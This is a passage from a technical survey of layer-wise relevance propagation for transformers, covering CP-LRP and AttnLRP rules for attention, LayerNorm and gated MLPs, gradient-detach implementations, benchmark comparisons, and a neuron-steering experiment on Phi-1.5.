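Ding and colleagues applied LRP to an attention-based translation model in 2017. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) used it to rank the attention heads of a translation transformer. A few heads in each layer received far more relevance than the rest, and many of these had a recognizable function, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject. In a separate experiment, Voita and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, to work with fewer heads. Removing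 38 of its 48 heads lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points, and the heads with recognizable functions were the last to be removed. This supports the ranking only loosely, because the fine-tuning also changed the encoder. The ranking also gave no scores for the source words.

Achtibat and colleagues analyse two difficulties in carrying relevance all the way back to the words. One is the softmax. Chefer and colleagues (2021), and apparently Ding and colleagues before them, used the identity rule there, as if the softmax were an ordinary activation. That rule is safe for functions that return zero at zero. A softmax returns positive weights even when all the matching scores are zero, so a score close to zero can receive a lot of relevance, and the next step back then divides by that score.

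If a query is (1, 1) and a key is (1, −0.999), the products of their components are 1 and −0.999, and the matching score is 0.001, ignoring the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. If this score has a relevance of 0.5, the ε-rule splits it into 500 and −499.5. The two shares still add up to 0.5, but each is about a thousand times larger than that in magnitude, which is too large to be useful, and earlier layers can enlarge them further.

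Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2021) replaced the identity rule with a linear approximation of the softmax and spread its constant term evenly over the inputs. This approach has the same weakness as the identity rule. Achtibat and colleagues tried both treatments on Llama 2 to explain one predicted token in an answer about Mount Everest. The scores ranged from about $-10^{15}$ to $10^{15}$, and the heatmaps looked like random noise. With the attention weights held constant, the scores stayed between −4 and 4.

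The other difficulty is the product of attention weights and values, because applying the ε-rule to both factors doubles the relevance, as Gradient × Input does. Chefer and colleagues rescaled the relevance assigned to each factor to restore the total, then combined the result with gradients in a form of attention rollout. In a second paper the same year, they dropped LRP and found that gradient-weighted attention alone was more faithful in layers where one sequence attends to another.

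### Rules for attention and LayerNorm

Ali and colleagues avoid both difficulties by sending no relevance into the softmax. Their method, now usually called CP-LRP (for "conservative propagation"), lets the model compute its attention weights as usual and then treats them as fixed numbers during the explanation. With fixed weights, an attention head is a linear layer from values to outputs, and the standard rule for linear layers applies to each vector entry:

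$$R(v_i) = \sum_j \frac{p_{ij}\, v_i}{\sum_m p_{mj}\, v_m}\, R(y_j).$$

In the earlier two-token example, the values are 1 and −1, the weights are 0.881 and 0.119, and the output is 0.762. The tokens' scores are now 0.881 and −0.119, and the query's score is 0. The scores sum to the output, and the second token's score is negative again, like its value.

The idea is older than its use in transformers. Arras and colleagues point out that it matches a rule for recurrent networks called "signal-take-all". Those networks multiply signals by gates that control how much of each signal passes, and the rule gives all the relevance to the signal.

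For LayerNorm, Ali and colleagues treat the divisor as a fixed number. Only the subtraction of the mean remains, which is linear. For a vector with $N$ entries,

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij} - 1/N)}{x_j - \mathrm{E}[x]}\, R(y_j),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The divisor itself cancels out. Ali and colleagues describe $N$ as the number of tokens, but standard LayerNorm takes its mean and variance over the features of a single token, as Wróbel and colleagues write it. $N$ is therefore the length of one token's vector, and the rule moves no relevance between tokens.

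For the LayerNorm inputs 3 and 1, where Gradient × Input gave two zeros, the scores for the first output are now 1.5 and −0.5, which sum to the output of 1. The second input's score is negative because increasing that input raises the mean that LayerNorm subtracts. For the inputs 3, 2 and 1, the scores are 2.449, −0.816 and −0.408, which sum to the output of 1.225. The 3 now has the largest score in magnitude, instead of the 2. RMSNorm subtracts no mean, so each input receives the relevance of its own output.

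### Detaching two terms in code

With constant weights and divisors, the attention and normalization layers are linear, and for linear layers LRP (with negligible $\epsilon$) and Gradient × Input give the same result. Programmers can therefore use ordinary gradient code and only need to mark the weights and divisors as constants. PyTorch's `detach()` does this by stopping the derivative from passing through a value while leaving the value unchanged.

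```
# attention head
p = softmax(q @ k.T / sqrt(d_k))
y = p.detach() @ v

# LayerNorm, over the features of each token
std = sqrt(variance(x) + eps)
y = (x - mean(x)) / std.detach()

# explanation: ordinary Gradient × Input on the modified model
grad = gradient of f with respect to the token vectors x
score[i] = sum(x[i] * grad[i])      # one score per token
```

Holding the attention weights and normalization factors constant in the gradient computation does not change the model's predictions. It makes the computation a little shorter, because it skips the softmax and the variance. On film-review sentences, Ali and colleagues measured 0.012 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.017 seconds for plain Gradient × Input.

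### A later derivation of the normalization rule

Ali and colleagues chose a constant divisor because it restores conservation. Achtibat and colleagues later derived the same treatment from a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by a linear part plus a constant (Proposition 3.4). They write the normalization step as $f_j(x) = x_j / g(x)$, where $g$ is the divisor. Expanding at the actual input gives Gradient × Input again, and the constant part of the expansion absorbs nearly all the relevance.

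They expand at zero instead. The numerator $x_j$ is zero there, so a small change in any other input has no effect on $f_j$, and $f_j$ has a nonzero slope only in $x_j$. They also assign the constant to $x_j$, the only input left, so $x_j$ receives all the relevance of $f_j$. This identity rule, combined with the linear rule for subtracting the mean, gives the same scores as CP-LRP. The identity rule is numerically safe here, unlike in the softmax, because normalization returns zero for a zero input.

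The derivation does not show that the linear approximation is accurate. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the slope at zero is $1/\sqrt{\epsilon} = 1{,}000$, whereas a layer whose input has a standard deviation of 1 multiplies $x_j$ by about 1. The constant must therefore cancel almost all of the linear part. The result depends on choosing zero as the reference point and assigning the constant to $x_j$, so the main support for the rule is still how well it performs in tests.

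### Results on nine datasets

Ali and colleagues tested the rules on seven text datasets and two graph datasets. The text tasks covered film reviews, tweets and dialogue. The graph tasks were recognizing digits (MNIST) and predicting whether a molecule inhibits a particular enzyme (BACE). The activation test is the insertion test described earlier, with unknown-word placeholders in place of a sentence's missing tokens. The table gives the area under the curve, and higher is better.

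| Dataset | Gradient × Input | Attention rule only | LayerNorm rule only | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | .847 | .855 | .907 | .908 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | .920 | .911 | .935 | .939 |
| Tweets: emotion | .652 | .675 | .735 | .750 |
| Tweets: hate speech | .772 | .797 | .829 | .838 |
| Tweets: sentiment | .651 | .668 | .710 | .713 |
| MELD (dialogue sentiment) | .591 | .594 | .632 | .635 |
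| SEMAINE (dialogue emotion) | .529 | .544 | .593 | .606 |
| BACE (molecules) | .646 | .645 | .702 | .707 |
| MNIST (digits as graphs) | .942 | .942 | .947 | .948 |

Using both rules gave the best result on every dataset, but most of the gain came from the LayerNorm rule. Averaged over the nine datasets, the attention rule alone raised the area by .009, the LayerNorm rule alone by .049, and both together by .055. The attention rule alone lowered the result on IMDB from .920 to .911 and made no real difference on BACE or MNIST. The LayerNorm rule's larger gain is consistent with the sizes of the two failures, since LayerNorm cancels almost all the relevance that passes through it, while attention miscounts relevance by a more moderate amount.

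The attention rule looks more useful in the pruning test, which removes elements in order of absolute score, smallest first, and measures the squared change in the model's output, so lower is better. On SST-2, Gradient × Input scored 2.10, the attention rule alone 2.02, the LayerNorm rule alone 1.78 and both together 1.56. Adding the attention rule helped more when the LayerNorm rule was already in use. On its own, it made pruning results slightly worse on the BACE, tweet sentiment and MELD datasets.

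On both tests, CP-LRP also beat every other method in the comparison, including attention rollout and gradient-weighted attention, but the comparison did not include Integrated Gradients. AttnLRP, a successor that Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, has since scored higher than CP-LRP on large language models.

Ali and colleagues also used CP-LRP to look for bias in DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify film reviews. They explained the difference between its positive and negative outputs and collected the scores of people's names. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. The names with the most positive scores were mostly common Western male ones, such as "Lee" and "Barry", while "Chan", "Saddam Hussein" and "Castro" were among those with the most negative. This approach has the advantage of using real reviews, whereas the usual alternative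 inserts names into template sentences, which may be unlike anything in the training data. But the scores depend on the reviews in which each name appears, so they do not show what would happen if one name replaced another in the same sentence.

### The activation inside the MLP

Ali and colleagues found that the scores on SST-2 and MNIST added up to totals much closer to the output than those from Gradient × Input, though still not exact. They attributed the remaining gap mainly to biases. They used the ordinary gradient in all other layers, including the activation inside each MLP. According to Arras and colleagues, early implementations of LRP for transformers had no rule for this activation, and the first complete implementation came from Eberle and colleagues in 2023.

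The omission is harmless for ReLU but not for GELU, which multiplies its input $z$ by a gate $\Phi(z)$ between 0 and 1. At $z = 1$, GELU outputs 0.841, but input times derivative is 1.083. At $z = -1$, the two have opposite signs, with an output of −0.159 and an input times derivative of 0.083. Detaching the gate as well, by computing `z * Phi(z).detach()`, makes input times derivative equal to the output. *RelP* (2025) uses this rule together with constant attention weights to find the internal components that produce a particular behaviour in a language model (circuit discovery).

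### No relevance for queries and keys

Holding the attention weights constant prevents relevance from flowing back from the output to the queries and keys. In the two-token example, changing the query from 1 to −1 swaps the weights and changes the output from 0.762 to −0.762, yet the query receives a score of 0 in both cases. CP-LRP therefore describes what each token contributed under the given attention weights, without explaining why the model assigned them.

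In self-attention, the token that supplies the query can still receive relevance through its own value and through the residual connection. If it only directs attention to other tokens, it may receive very little. For example, the word "capital" in a question about a country could matter because it causes a head to retrieve the right city. Achtibat and colleagues add that CP-LRP cannot be used to study the query and key layers, which matters to researchers who want to explain internal units as well as input tokens.

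CP-LRP scores can also differ from the effect of removing a token, because removal changes the remaining tokens' attention weights. Deleting the second token raises the output from 0.762 to 1, so its leave-one-out score is −0.238, twice its CP-LRP score of −0.119. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines this kind of disagreement in trained models.

### Methods from 2026 that keep attention fixed

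Some newer methods for images still hold attention constant, partly because doing so reduces noise. Achtibat and colleagues themselves recommend bypassing the softmax in standard vision transformers when speed matters, because they found that this made little difference to faithfulness there.

*DAVE*, the method of Wróbel and colleagues, extends the approach to every layer. To drop operator variation, it gives each layer two identical copies of its input and blocks the gradient through one of them, which holds attention weights, LayerNorm divisors and activation gates constant. Wróbel and colleagues argue that an explanation should describe the transformation the model applied to this picture, not how the model reacts to tiny changes. *DAVE* also averages maps over several copies of the picture, each with added noise and a random flip, shift and rotation of up to 20 degrees. It reverses the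 flip, shift and rotation on each map before averaging. The averaging restores some of the transformation's variation between similar pictures without the gradient's sharp fluctuations.

The localization results quoted earlier come from 500 mosaics, each made of four pictures from different classes. By the formula in the appendix, the score is the share of positive relevance that falls in the correct quarter, so an uninformative map would score about 25%. The main text instead describes the score as whether the highest-scoring point falls on the object. *DAVE* beat the best competitor by about 8 and 12 percentage points on two of the four models, but by less than 2 points on the other two. In another test, based on the share of positive relevance inside a box around the object, the method of Chefer and colleagues scored slightly higher than *DAVE* on one model (80.8% against 78.6%). Because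 *DAVE* also averages over altered pictures, its lead does not show how much of the benefit comes from keeping attention fixed.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) uses game theory to arrive at the same treatment of attention. It describes the backward pass as a game in which two players trace a path from the output to the input, neuron by neuron. The turn passes to the other player only when the path crosses a negative weight. An input's relevance is the total weight of the paths that reach it with one player to move, minus the total weight of those that reach it with the other to move. With suitable rules, this relevance equals the gradient or a standard form of LRP in ReLU networks. At an attention head, a fixed "oracle" chooses the next token with probabilities equal to the attention weights, and the path continues only through the values.

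The framework also allows new variants, such as one that concentrates on the strongest paths. In a vision transformer, this variant placed 71.1% of the relevance inside the object's outline, compared with 64.4% for the best existing methods. Letting the full gradient pass through attention reduced this share to 62.4%. This is fairly direct evidence that holding attention weights constant helps localization, although the comparison used settings already selected for localization, which may favour the fixed version.

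The basic version, without the extra concentration on strong paths, placed only 50.9% of the relevance inside the outline. The sharper maps were also less faithful than AttnLRP's. When the experimenters changed the highest-ranked pixels first, AttnLRP scored 6.43 and the new variant 7.48, where lower is better. A version tuned for faithfulness scored 6.78, still worse than AttnLRP. A model can use evidence outside the object, so a map that covers only the object may leave out something that mattered. Another concern is that the basic version's maps changed less than any other method's when the experimenters replaced the vision transformer's weights with random numbers, and still had a correlation of 0.454 with the original maps.

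*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) holds attention weights and divisors constant in vision transformers that shrink the image grid in stages. Merging neighbouring patches and moving them between windows are linear operations or simple rearrangements, so they need no new kind of rule. Nishankar and colleagues found that a naive extension of AttnLRP to these models, which used plain gradients wherever a rule was missing, made the relevance either vanish or grow several times too large. The faulty maps still did well in localization tests, because even a map whose scores sum to zero has a highest point.

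On EfficientViT, one of these models, the highest point of the *HiLRP* map fell on the object in 97% of cases, compared with 55% for competing methods. However, Nishankar and colleagues found that when the objects are large and centred, a fixed bright spot in the middle of the picture scores almost perfectly on this test without using the model.

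## Sending relevance through the softmax and the matrix products

In the two-token example, reversing the query reverses the output, but CP-LRP gives the query a score of zero both times. CP-LRP holds the attention weights constant, so it needs no rules for the softmax or for products in which both factors depend on the input. Assigning relevance to queries and keys requires both rules, which Achtibat and colleagues' AttnLRP provides. AttnLRP treats LayerNorm and RMSNorm as CP-LRP does.

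### A linear part and a remainder

Suppose an operation turns inputs $x_i$ into outputs $f_j$. A first-order Taylor expansion writes each output as a linear part plus a remainder:

$$f_j(x) = \sum_i J_{ji}\, x_i + \tilde b_j.$$

AttnLRP takes the derivatives $J_{ji} = \partial f_j/\partial x_i$ at the actual input for the softmax and for products. The remainder $\tilde b_j$ is whatever makes the equation exact. Achtibat and colleagues call it a bias, because it resembles the bias of a linear layer: it is the part of the output that the linear terms do not account for. Multiplying both sides by $R(f_j)/f_j$ turns the equation into a division of relevance:

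$$R(f_j) = \sum_i J_{ji}\, x_i\, \frac{R(f_j)}{f_j} + \tilde b_j\, \frac{R(f_j)}{f_j}.$$

Each input receives its own term in the sum. The last term belongs to the bias, and relevance that stays there doesn't reach the tokens. To conserve relevance among the inputs, a rule must either spread the bias's share over them or leave the bias out and rescale the remaining terms.

Spreading relevance leads to the division by near-zero numbers described earlier, unless the output is zero whenever one of the inputs is. This condition holds for a product but not for a softmax.

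### The softmax rule

Take a single query, and write $s_i$ for its matching scores and $p_i$ for the attention weights. The derivative of $p_j$ with respect to $s_i$ is $p_j(1 - p_j)$ when $i = j$ and $-p_j p_i$ otherwise. Putting these into the formula and adding up what each matching score receives from all the weights gives

$$R(s_i) = s_i \Bigl( R(p_i) - p_i \sum_j R(p_j) \Bigr).$$

The bracket is the difference between the relevance that arrived at token $i$'s weight and the amount that weight would have received if the total relevance had been divided in proportion to the weights. The rule multiplies this difference by the matching score.

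Here, the bias retains its share of the relevance. If all $N$ matching scores are zero, the linear part is zero, but each weight is still $1/N$, all of it from the bias. In general, the bias of weight $p_j$ is $p_j(1 - s_j + \bar s)$, where $\bar s$ is the average matching score under the weights. In the two-token example, the first weight, 0.881, is the sum of 0.210 from the matching scores and 0.671 from the bias. The second weight, 0.119, is the sum of −0.210 from the matching scores and 0.329 from the bias.

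The second weight also shows why it would be a mistake to leave out the bias and rescale. Its linear part is −0.210, but the weight itself is positive, so dividing by the linear part alone would reverse the sign of the relevance.

Letting the bias absorb relevance removes the instability of the earlier methods. In the earlier example with a matching score of 0.001, the identity rule led to shares of 500 and −499.5. Under the new rule, if the bracket equals 0.5, the score receives $0.001 \times 0.5 = 0.0005$. Dividing that in proportion to the two components gives shares of only 0.5 and −0.4995. On the question about Mount Everest, the older treatments produced scores of around $10^{15}$, while AttnLRP's scores stayed between −4 and 4, like CP-LRP's. AttnLRP also gave the correct digit in the text the highest score, while CP-LRP put much of its relevance on the marker that opens the text.

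Arras and colleagues point out that the softmax rule is Gradient × Input applied to the softmax, so it shares a weakness of gradients. When one weight is close to 1, the softmax is nearly flat, so its derivatives almost vanish and the bias absorbs nearly all the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues warn that this could distort explanations of a model's final probabilities, which also come from a softmax. They explain logits instead, and suggest raising the final softmax's temperature if the probabilities need to be explained.

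### Splitting products equally

For a product of $N$ factors, the linear part is $N$ times the output, so the bias is $-(N-1)$ times the output. Spreading this bias evenly over the factors gives each one $1/N$ of the relevance, and so does leaving the bias out and rescaling.

Shapley values also split a product's relevance equally among its factors. They come from game theory and credit each input with its average effect over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. With a zero baseline, the product stays at zero until the last factor is added, and each factor is equally likely to be last. Integrated Gradients, again with a zero baseline, gave each factor ½ in the earlier example. Arras and colleagues trace a similar equal split to 2019 work on recurrent networks.

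The attention output is a sum of products, so the rule for it has two steps. For entry $d$ of the output, $y_{jd} = \sum_i p_{ij} v_{id}$, the ε-rule first divides the relevance among the summands in proportion to their size. Each summand then gives half to its weight and half to its value:

$$R(p_{ij}) = \sum_d \frac{p_{ij}\, v_{id}}{2\,y_{jd} + \epsilon}\, R(y_{jd}), \qquad R(v_{id}) = \sum_j \frac{p_{ij}\, v_{id}}{2\,y_{jd} + \epsilon}\, R(y_{jd}).$$

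The factor of 2 corrects the double counting described earlier. The weights and the values each receive half the relevance, and the two halves add up to the original except for the small amount that $\epsilon$ absorbs. The same rule applies to the product of queries and keys.

If relevance is split equally between the two factors of each product, the result depends on how a program groups the factors. Computing $abc$ as $(ab)c$ gives half the relevance to $c$ and a quarter each to $a$ and $b$, while computing it as $a(bc)$ gives half to $a$. The rule therefore violates implementation invariance.

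### Where relevance disappears

The softmax is the only operation in the list whose rule loses relevance by design:

| Operation | AttnLRP rule | Is relevance conserved? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | ε-rule | Yes, except for biases and $\epsilon$ |
| Activation (GELU, SiLU) | Identity rule | Yes |
| Division in LayerNorm or RMSNorm | Identity rule | Yes |
| Entry-by-entry product | Equal split | Yes, exactly |
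| Matrix product | ε-rule, then equal split | Yes, except for $\epsilon$ |
| Softmax | Gradient × Input | No, the bias absorbs part |

None of these rules gives a token's position a score of its own.

The two-token example shows how much can disappear. The tokens have values of 1 and −1, the query is 1, and the output of 0.762 is the sum of 0.8808 and −0.1192. Each summand gives half to its value and half to its weight. The values receive 0.4404 and −0.0596, and so do the weights. The relevance on the weights totals 0.3808 and enters the softmax rule:

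$$R(s_1) = 1 \times (0.4404 - 0.8808 \times 0.3808) = 0.105,$$
$$R(s_2) = -1 \times (-0.0596 - 0.1192 \times 0.3808) = 0.105.$$

The matching scores receive 0.210 in total, so the bias has absorbed 0.171. Half of each matching score's 0.105 then goes to the query and half to a key. A token's score is the sum of what its value and its key received.

| | Gradient × Input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
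| First token (1) | 1.091 | 0.881 | 0.493 |
| Second token (−1) | 0.091 | −0.119 | −0.007 |
| Query | 0.420 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Sum of scores | 1.602 | 0.762 | 0.591 |
| Absorbed by the softmax bias | | | 0.171 |

The query now has a score of 0.105, only about a seventh of the output, which is modest for an input that determines the output's sign. The second token is almost neutral, because its value lowers the output while its low matching score keeps its weight small. CP-LRP counts only the effect of the value. Deleting the token raises the output by 0.238, so CP-LRP comes closer to the effect of removal in this case.

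AttnLRP's scores are also a weighted version of the Gradient × Input scores. Relevance passes through one product to reach a value and two to reach a key or the query, so the contribution through the values is halved and the contributions through the keys and the query are divided by four. For the first token, that is $0.881/2 + 0.210/4 = 0.493$.

The bias therefore absorbs half the difference between the output and the covariance of matching scores and values, here $(0.762 - 0.420)/2 = 0.171$. Its share of the output grows as attention becomes more concentrated. With a query of 0.1, the weights are nearly equal and the bias absorbs 0.3% of the output. With a query of 3, almost all the weight is on the first token and the bias absorbs 49%. The query's share then falls below 1%, although the query still determines which token the head attends to.

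At that extreme, AttnLRP gives the same scores as CP-LRP at half the size. The halving does not affect the ranking within one head, but it can change the ranking in a full transformer, because relevance that passes through the residual connection around the head is not halved. It also means that a token's AttnLRP score is not strictly a share of the logit, since an unknown part of the logit stays in the softmax layers.

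### Halving gradients in code

The original software replaced the backward computation of every layer. Arras and colleagues found a simpler way, which extends the detaching trick used for CP-LRP. To halve the relevance that flows back through a product, a program writes the product as the sum of two halves and detaches one of them. The value stays the same and the gradient halves:

```
def halve(z):
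    return 0.5 * z + (0.5 * z).detach()

# attention head
s = halve(q @ k.T) / sqrt(d_k)
p = softmax(s)              # ordinary gradient
y = halve(p @ v)
```

The softmax needs no change, because its rule is already Gradient × Input. Normalization divisors and activation ratios stay detached, as in CP-LRP. Multiplying the token vectors by the resulting gradients gives the AttnLRP scores. In tests by Arras and colleagues, this version ran 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the original software on BERT and 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model.

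The *Quickstart* guide to LXT, the software library for AttnLRP, now recommends this version. It also warns that GPT-2's logits are mostly negative, which can reverse a heatmap's signs, especially for short prompts. The guide suggests explaining the difference between the chosen logit and the average of all logits, or using CP-LRP, which Arras and colleagues found more accurate than AttnLRP on GPT-2. The library's package page, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, adds that scores for Qwen 3 are skewed toward the first token. LRP is patented, so the library is free only for personal and scientific use.

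The library needs adapting to each new architecture. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, instead attach the rules to basic operations such as additions and matrix products, which all architectures share. Software that computes gradients already records these operations, but it stores only the values that gradients require. For example, an addition has a derivative of 1, so the software discards both inputs, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. Their method postpones such a step until it has recovered the missing numbers from elsewhere in the record. With rules for 47 operations, it covered 99.92% of the recorded steps in 15 architectures.

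### Tests on language models

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP in two ways. The first is the perturbation test described earlier, which removes elements in both orders and measures the area between the two curves. They set each removed element to zero, and the score is the average logit of the least-relevant-first run minus that of the most-relevant-first run. On a vision transformer, for example, AttnLRP's averages were 7.67 and 1.48, for a score of 6.19.

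Blücher and colleagues proposed this difference as a measure in 2024. Both runs feed the model off-distribution inputs, so subtracting one from the other should cancel part of the damage that such inputs cause regardless of order. The cancellation is probably incomplete because the two runs use different partial inputs.

For text, the test replaces a token's whole vector with zeros. It used 4,000 samples for each of two tasks on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. One task was classifying IMDB film reviews, for which the experimenters trained only a final linear layer. The other was predicting the next word of a Wikipedia article from its first 512 tokens.

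The second kind of test uses SQuAD v2, a question-answering dataset that marks the passage containing each answer. For questions that Mixtral 8x7B and Flan-T5-XL each answered correctly, the test measures how often the highest-scoring token lies in the marked passage (top-1 accuracy). It assumes that the model relies only on that passage. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this is not quite accurate and use the results to identify a trend.

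| Method | ImageNet (ViT-B-16) | IMDB (Llama 2) | Wikipedia (Llama 2) | SQuAD v2 (Mixtral) | SQuAD v2 (Flan-T5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| AtMan | 0.70 | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | | | | |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
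| CP-LRP, ε-rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 | | | | |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The first three columns give perturbation scores, and the last two give top-1 accuracy. AtMan suppresses the attention paid to one token at a time and records the effect. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from altered copies of the input, here 2,000 per picture.

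AttnLRP scores highest in every column, though it ties for first on Flan-T5. On Llama 2, its lead over CP-LRP is many times the standard errors, which are at most 0.05 for IMDB and 0.13 for Wikipedia. On Mixtral, CP-LRP does worse than plain Gradient × Input, and AttnLRP nearly doubles its accuracy.

Gradient-weighted rollout does surprisingly well for a method that considers only attention. It beat CP-LRP on Wikipedia, matched AttnLRP on Flan-T5 and was five percentage points behind it on Mixtral. It did worse on a stricter measure, the overlap between all positively scored tokens and the marked answer. On Flan-T5 this overlap was 0.53 for rollout and 0.84 for AttnLRP, because rollout spreads positive scores over much of the background. On Mixtral, however, AtMan had a higher overlap than AttnLRP, at 0.83 compared with 0.72.

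### How much of the gain comes from attention

AttnLRP also differs from CP-LRP outside attention. Llama 2 and Mixtral use gated MLPs, in which two linear layers take the same token vector as input, a SiLU activation follows one of them, and the model multiplies the two results entry by entry. Mixtral is also a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, a small router scores several MLPs, called experts, selects the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs with softmax weights. Gates and routers both multiply two input-dependent quantities, so AttnLRP's equal split applies to them too.

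Ali and colleagues did not discuss either component. To make a comparison possible, Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP in the same spirit, holding the activated half of the gate and the router's weights constant. They then switched from CP-LRP's rules to AttnLRP's one component at a time:

| Components using AttnLRP's rules | IMDB (Llama 2) | Wikipedia (Llama 2) | SQuAD v2 (Mixtral) | SQuAD v2 (Flan-T5) |
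|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Attention and gated MLPs | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 | |
| Attention, gated MLPs and router | | | 0.96 | |

On Llama 2, the attention rules account for about half of the improvement, and the equal split in the gated MLPs accounts for the rest. On Mixtral, attention accounts for 20 of the 46 percentage points of improvement, the gated MLPs for 8 and the router for 18. These shares might differ if the components were changed in another order. The paper describes Flan-T5 as having neither gates nor a router, which fits its small gain.

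Routers also cause problems for Integrated Gradients, because they may choose different experts at different points on the path from the baseline to the input. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) tested such a model on 60 questions and measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output from baseline to input. This error was large and unstable when the router chose afresh at each point, and holding the choice fixed removed most of it. On some softmax-routed models, though, neither setting made the error small. AttnLRP works at the actual input, so it has to handle only the experts the model used.

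A later comparison separates the attention rules from the rest. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, studied transformers that read the activity of genes in a cell and predict the type of cell. They used the same kind of perturbation test:

| Model | Gradient × Input | Integrated Gradients | LRP, constant attention weights | LRP, AttnLRP's attention rules |
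|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | −0.600 | 1.160 | 1.198 | 1.283 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | −0.121 | 0.068 | 1.085 | 0.945 |
| scGPT | 0.268 | −1.576 | 4.948 | 5.140 |

AttnLRP's rules were 4% to 7% better on two of the models and 13% worse on Gemma 2. Both versions of LRP did much better than Gradient × Input, so the choice between them mattered much less than using LRP at all. For Gemma 2, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues chose to treat attention weights as constant and to split relevance equally in products elsewhere in the network. In another model, which predicts how a cell responds when one gene changes, replacing AttnLRP's attention rules with constant weights in one part of the network barely changed the ranking of genes (rank correlations of 0.999 and 0.946).

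These results support the equal split for gates and routers more consistently than they support sending relevance through the attention softmax. Using the softmax step clearly helped on Llama 2 and Mixtral, but its value seems to depend on the model.

### Vision transformers and the choice of γ

On images, the γ-rule matters far more than the treatment of attention. On ViT-B-16, it raised CP-LRP's score from 2.53 to 6.06 and AttnLRP's from 2.79 to 6.19, whereas AttnLRP's attention rules added only 0.1 to 0.3. CP-LRP and AttnLRP also scored close together on two larger vision transformers, with 6.97 and 7.17 on one and 5.99 and 6.06 on the other. Achtibat and colleagues proposed the version of CP-LRP that nearly matches AttnLRP here, since Ali and colleagues had not used the γ-rule.

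The γ-rule has to be tuned. Achtibat and colleagues searched over combinations of rules and chose $\gamma = 0.25$ for the convolution applied to the image patches, $\gamma = 0.05$ for the linear layers outside attention, and the ε-rule for the linear layers inside it. They judged the combinations by the same perturbation test that produced the final scores, which may make those scores somewhat optimistic. The comparison between AttnLRP and CP-LRP is still fair, since the search covered both methods and gave them the same settings.

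They give no assurance that the settings suit other models, and call the search computationally demanding. LXT's guide offers a quicker method, which is to compute heatmaps for 15 combinations of γ and compare them by eye. This is risky because a person will tend to pick the map that marks the object most neatly, even if the model relied on the background.

### Cost compared with removing tokens

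AttnLRP requires one forward and one backward pass, regardless of input length. A method that perturbs one token at a time needs a forward pass for each token, or about 4,000 passes for the longest SQuAD prompts in these tests. To score internal units, it must also repeat this work at every layer, whereas AttnLRP scores all of them in a single backward pass.

Perturbation needs less memory than a backward pass because it keeps nothing from one pass to the next, while a backward pass needs the activations of all the layers. Checkpointing reduces this by storing only some of the activations and recomputing the others, which requires a second forward pass. Memory then grows with the square root of the number of layers. Even so, AttnLRP ran out of memory on Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters when Achtibat and colleagues lengthened the prompt toward the model's limit of 4,096 tokens. They used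 four GPUs with 160 gigabytes of memory in total, and a perturbation method could handle the full length on the same machine.

### The ice bear experiment

The scores for internal units can show which neurons contributed to a prediction. Achtibat and colleagues demonstrated this with neurons in the hidden layer of the MLPs in Phi-1.5, a small language model. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the token's representation, scaled by the neuron's activation. Comparing that vector with the model's vectors for words shows which words the neuron makes more likely.

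Given a prompt about where the ice bear lives, the model predicted "Arctic". AttnLRP ranked the neurons by their relevance to that prediction, and neuron 3948 in layer 17 stood out. To find out what it responds to, the researchers collected the sentences from Wikipedia summaries that activated it most, then applied AttnLRP to the neuron's own activation to see which words were responsible. The sentences were about low temperatures, and the neuron's vector favoured words such as "freezing", "Arctic" and "skiing".

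For a second prompt, about children who love sugar, the same method identified neuron 5687 in layer 18, which promotes words about sweets. The experimenters switched off the cold neuron, strongly amplified the sweets neuron and asked again where ice bears live. The model answered that they live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying a third neuron, associated with dryness and sand, changed the answer to "desert".

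Changing the neurons tests the explanation directly, which a heatmap alone cannot do. But strongly amplifying a neuron that promotes words about sweets would probably produce such words regardless of how the neuron was found. A better test of the ranking would be to switch off the most relevant neurons one by one, over many prompts, and compare each change in the logit with the neuron's relevance score.

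The experiment also does not depend on the softmax rule, because the neurons are in the MLPs, which CP-LRP can score as well. Only AttnLRP can score the queries and keys, and Achtibat and colleagues left doing so for later work.

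## How the transformer rules fare on equivalent networks, token removal and known answers

Achtibat and colleagues judged AttnLRP mainly by perturbation curves and by whether the top-scoring token fell inside a marked answer. Later studies compared it with CP-LRP in other ways, and neither method did better in all of these comparisons.

### Equal functions, unequal scores

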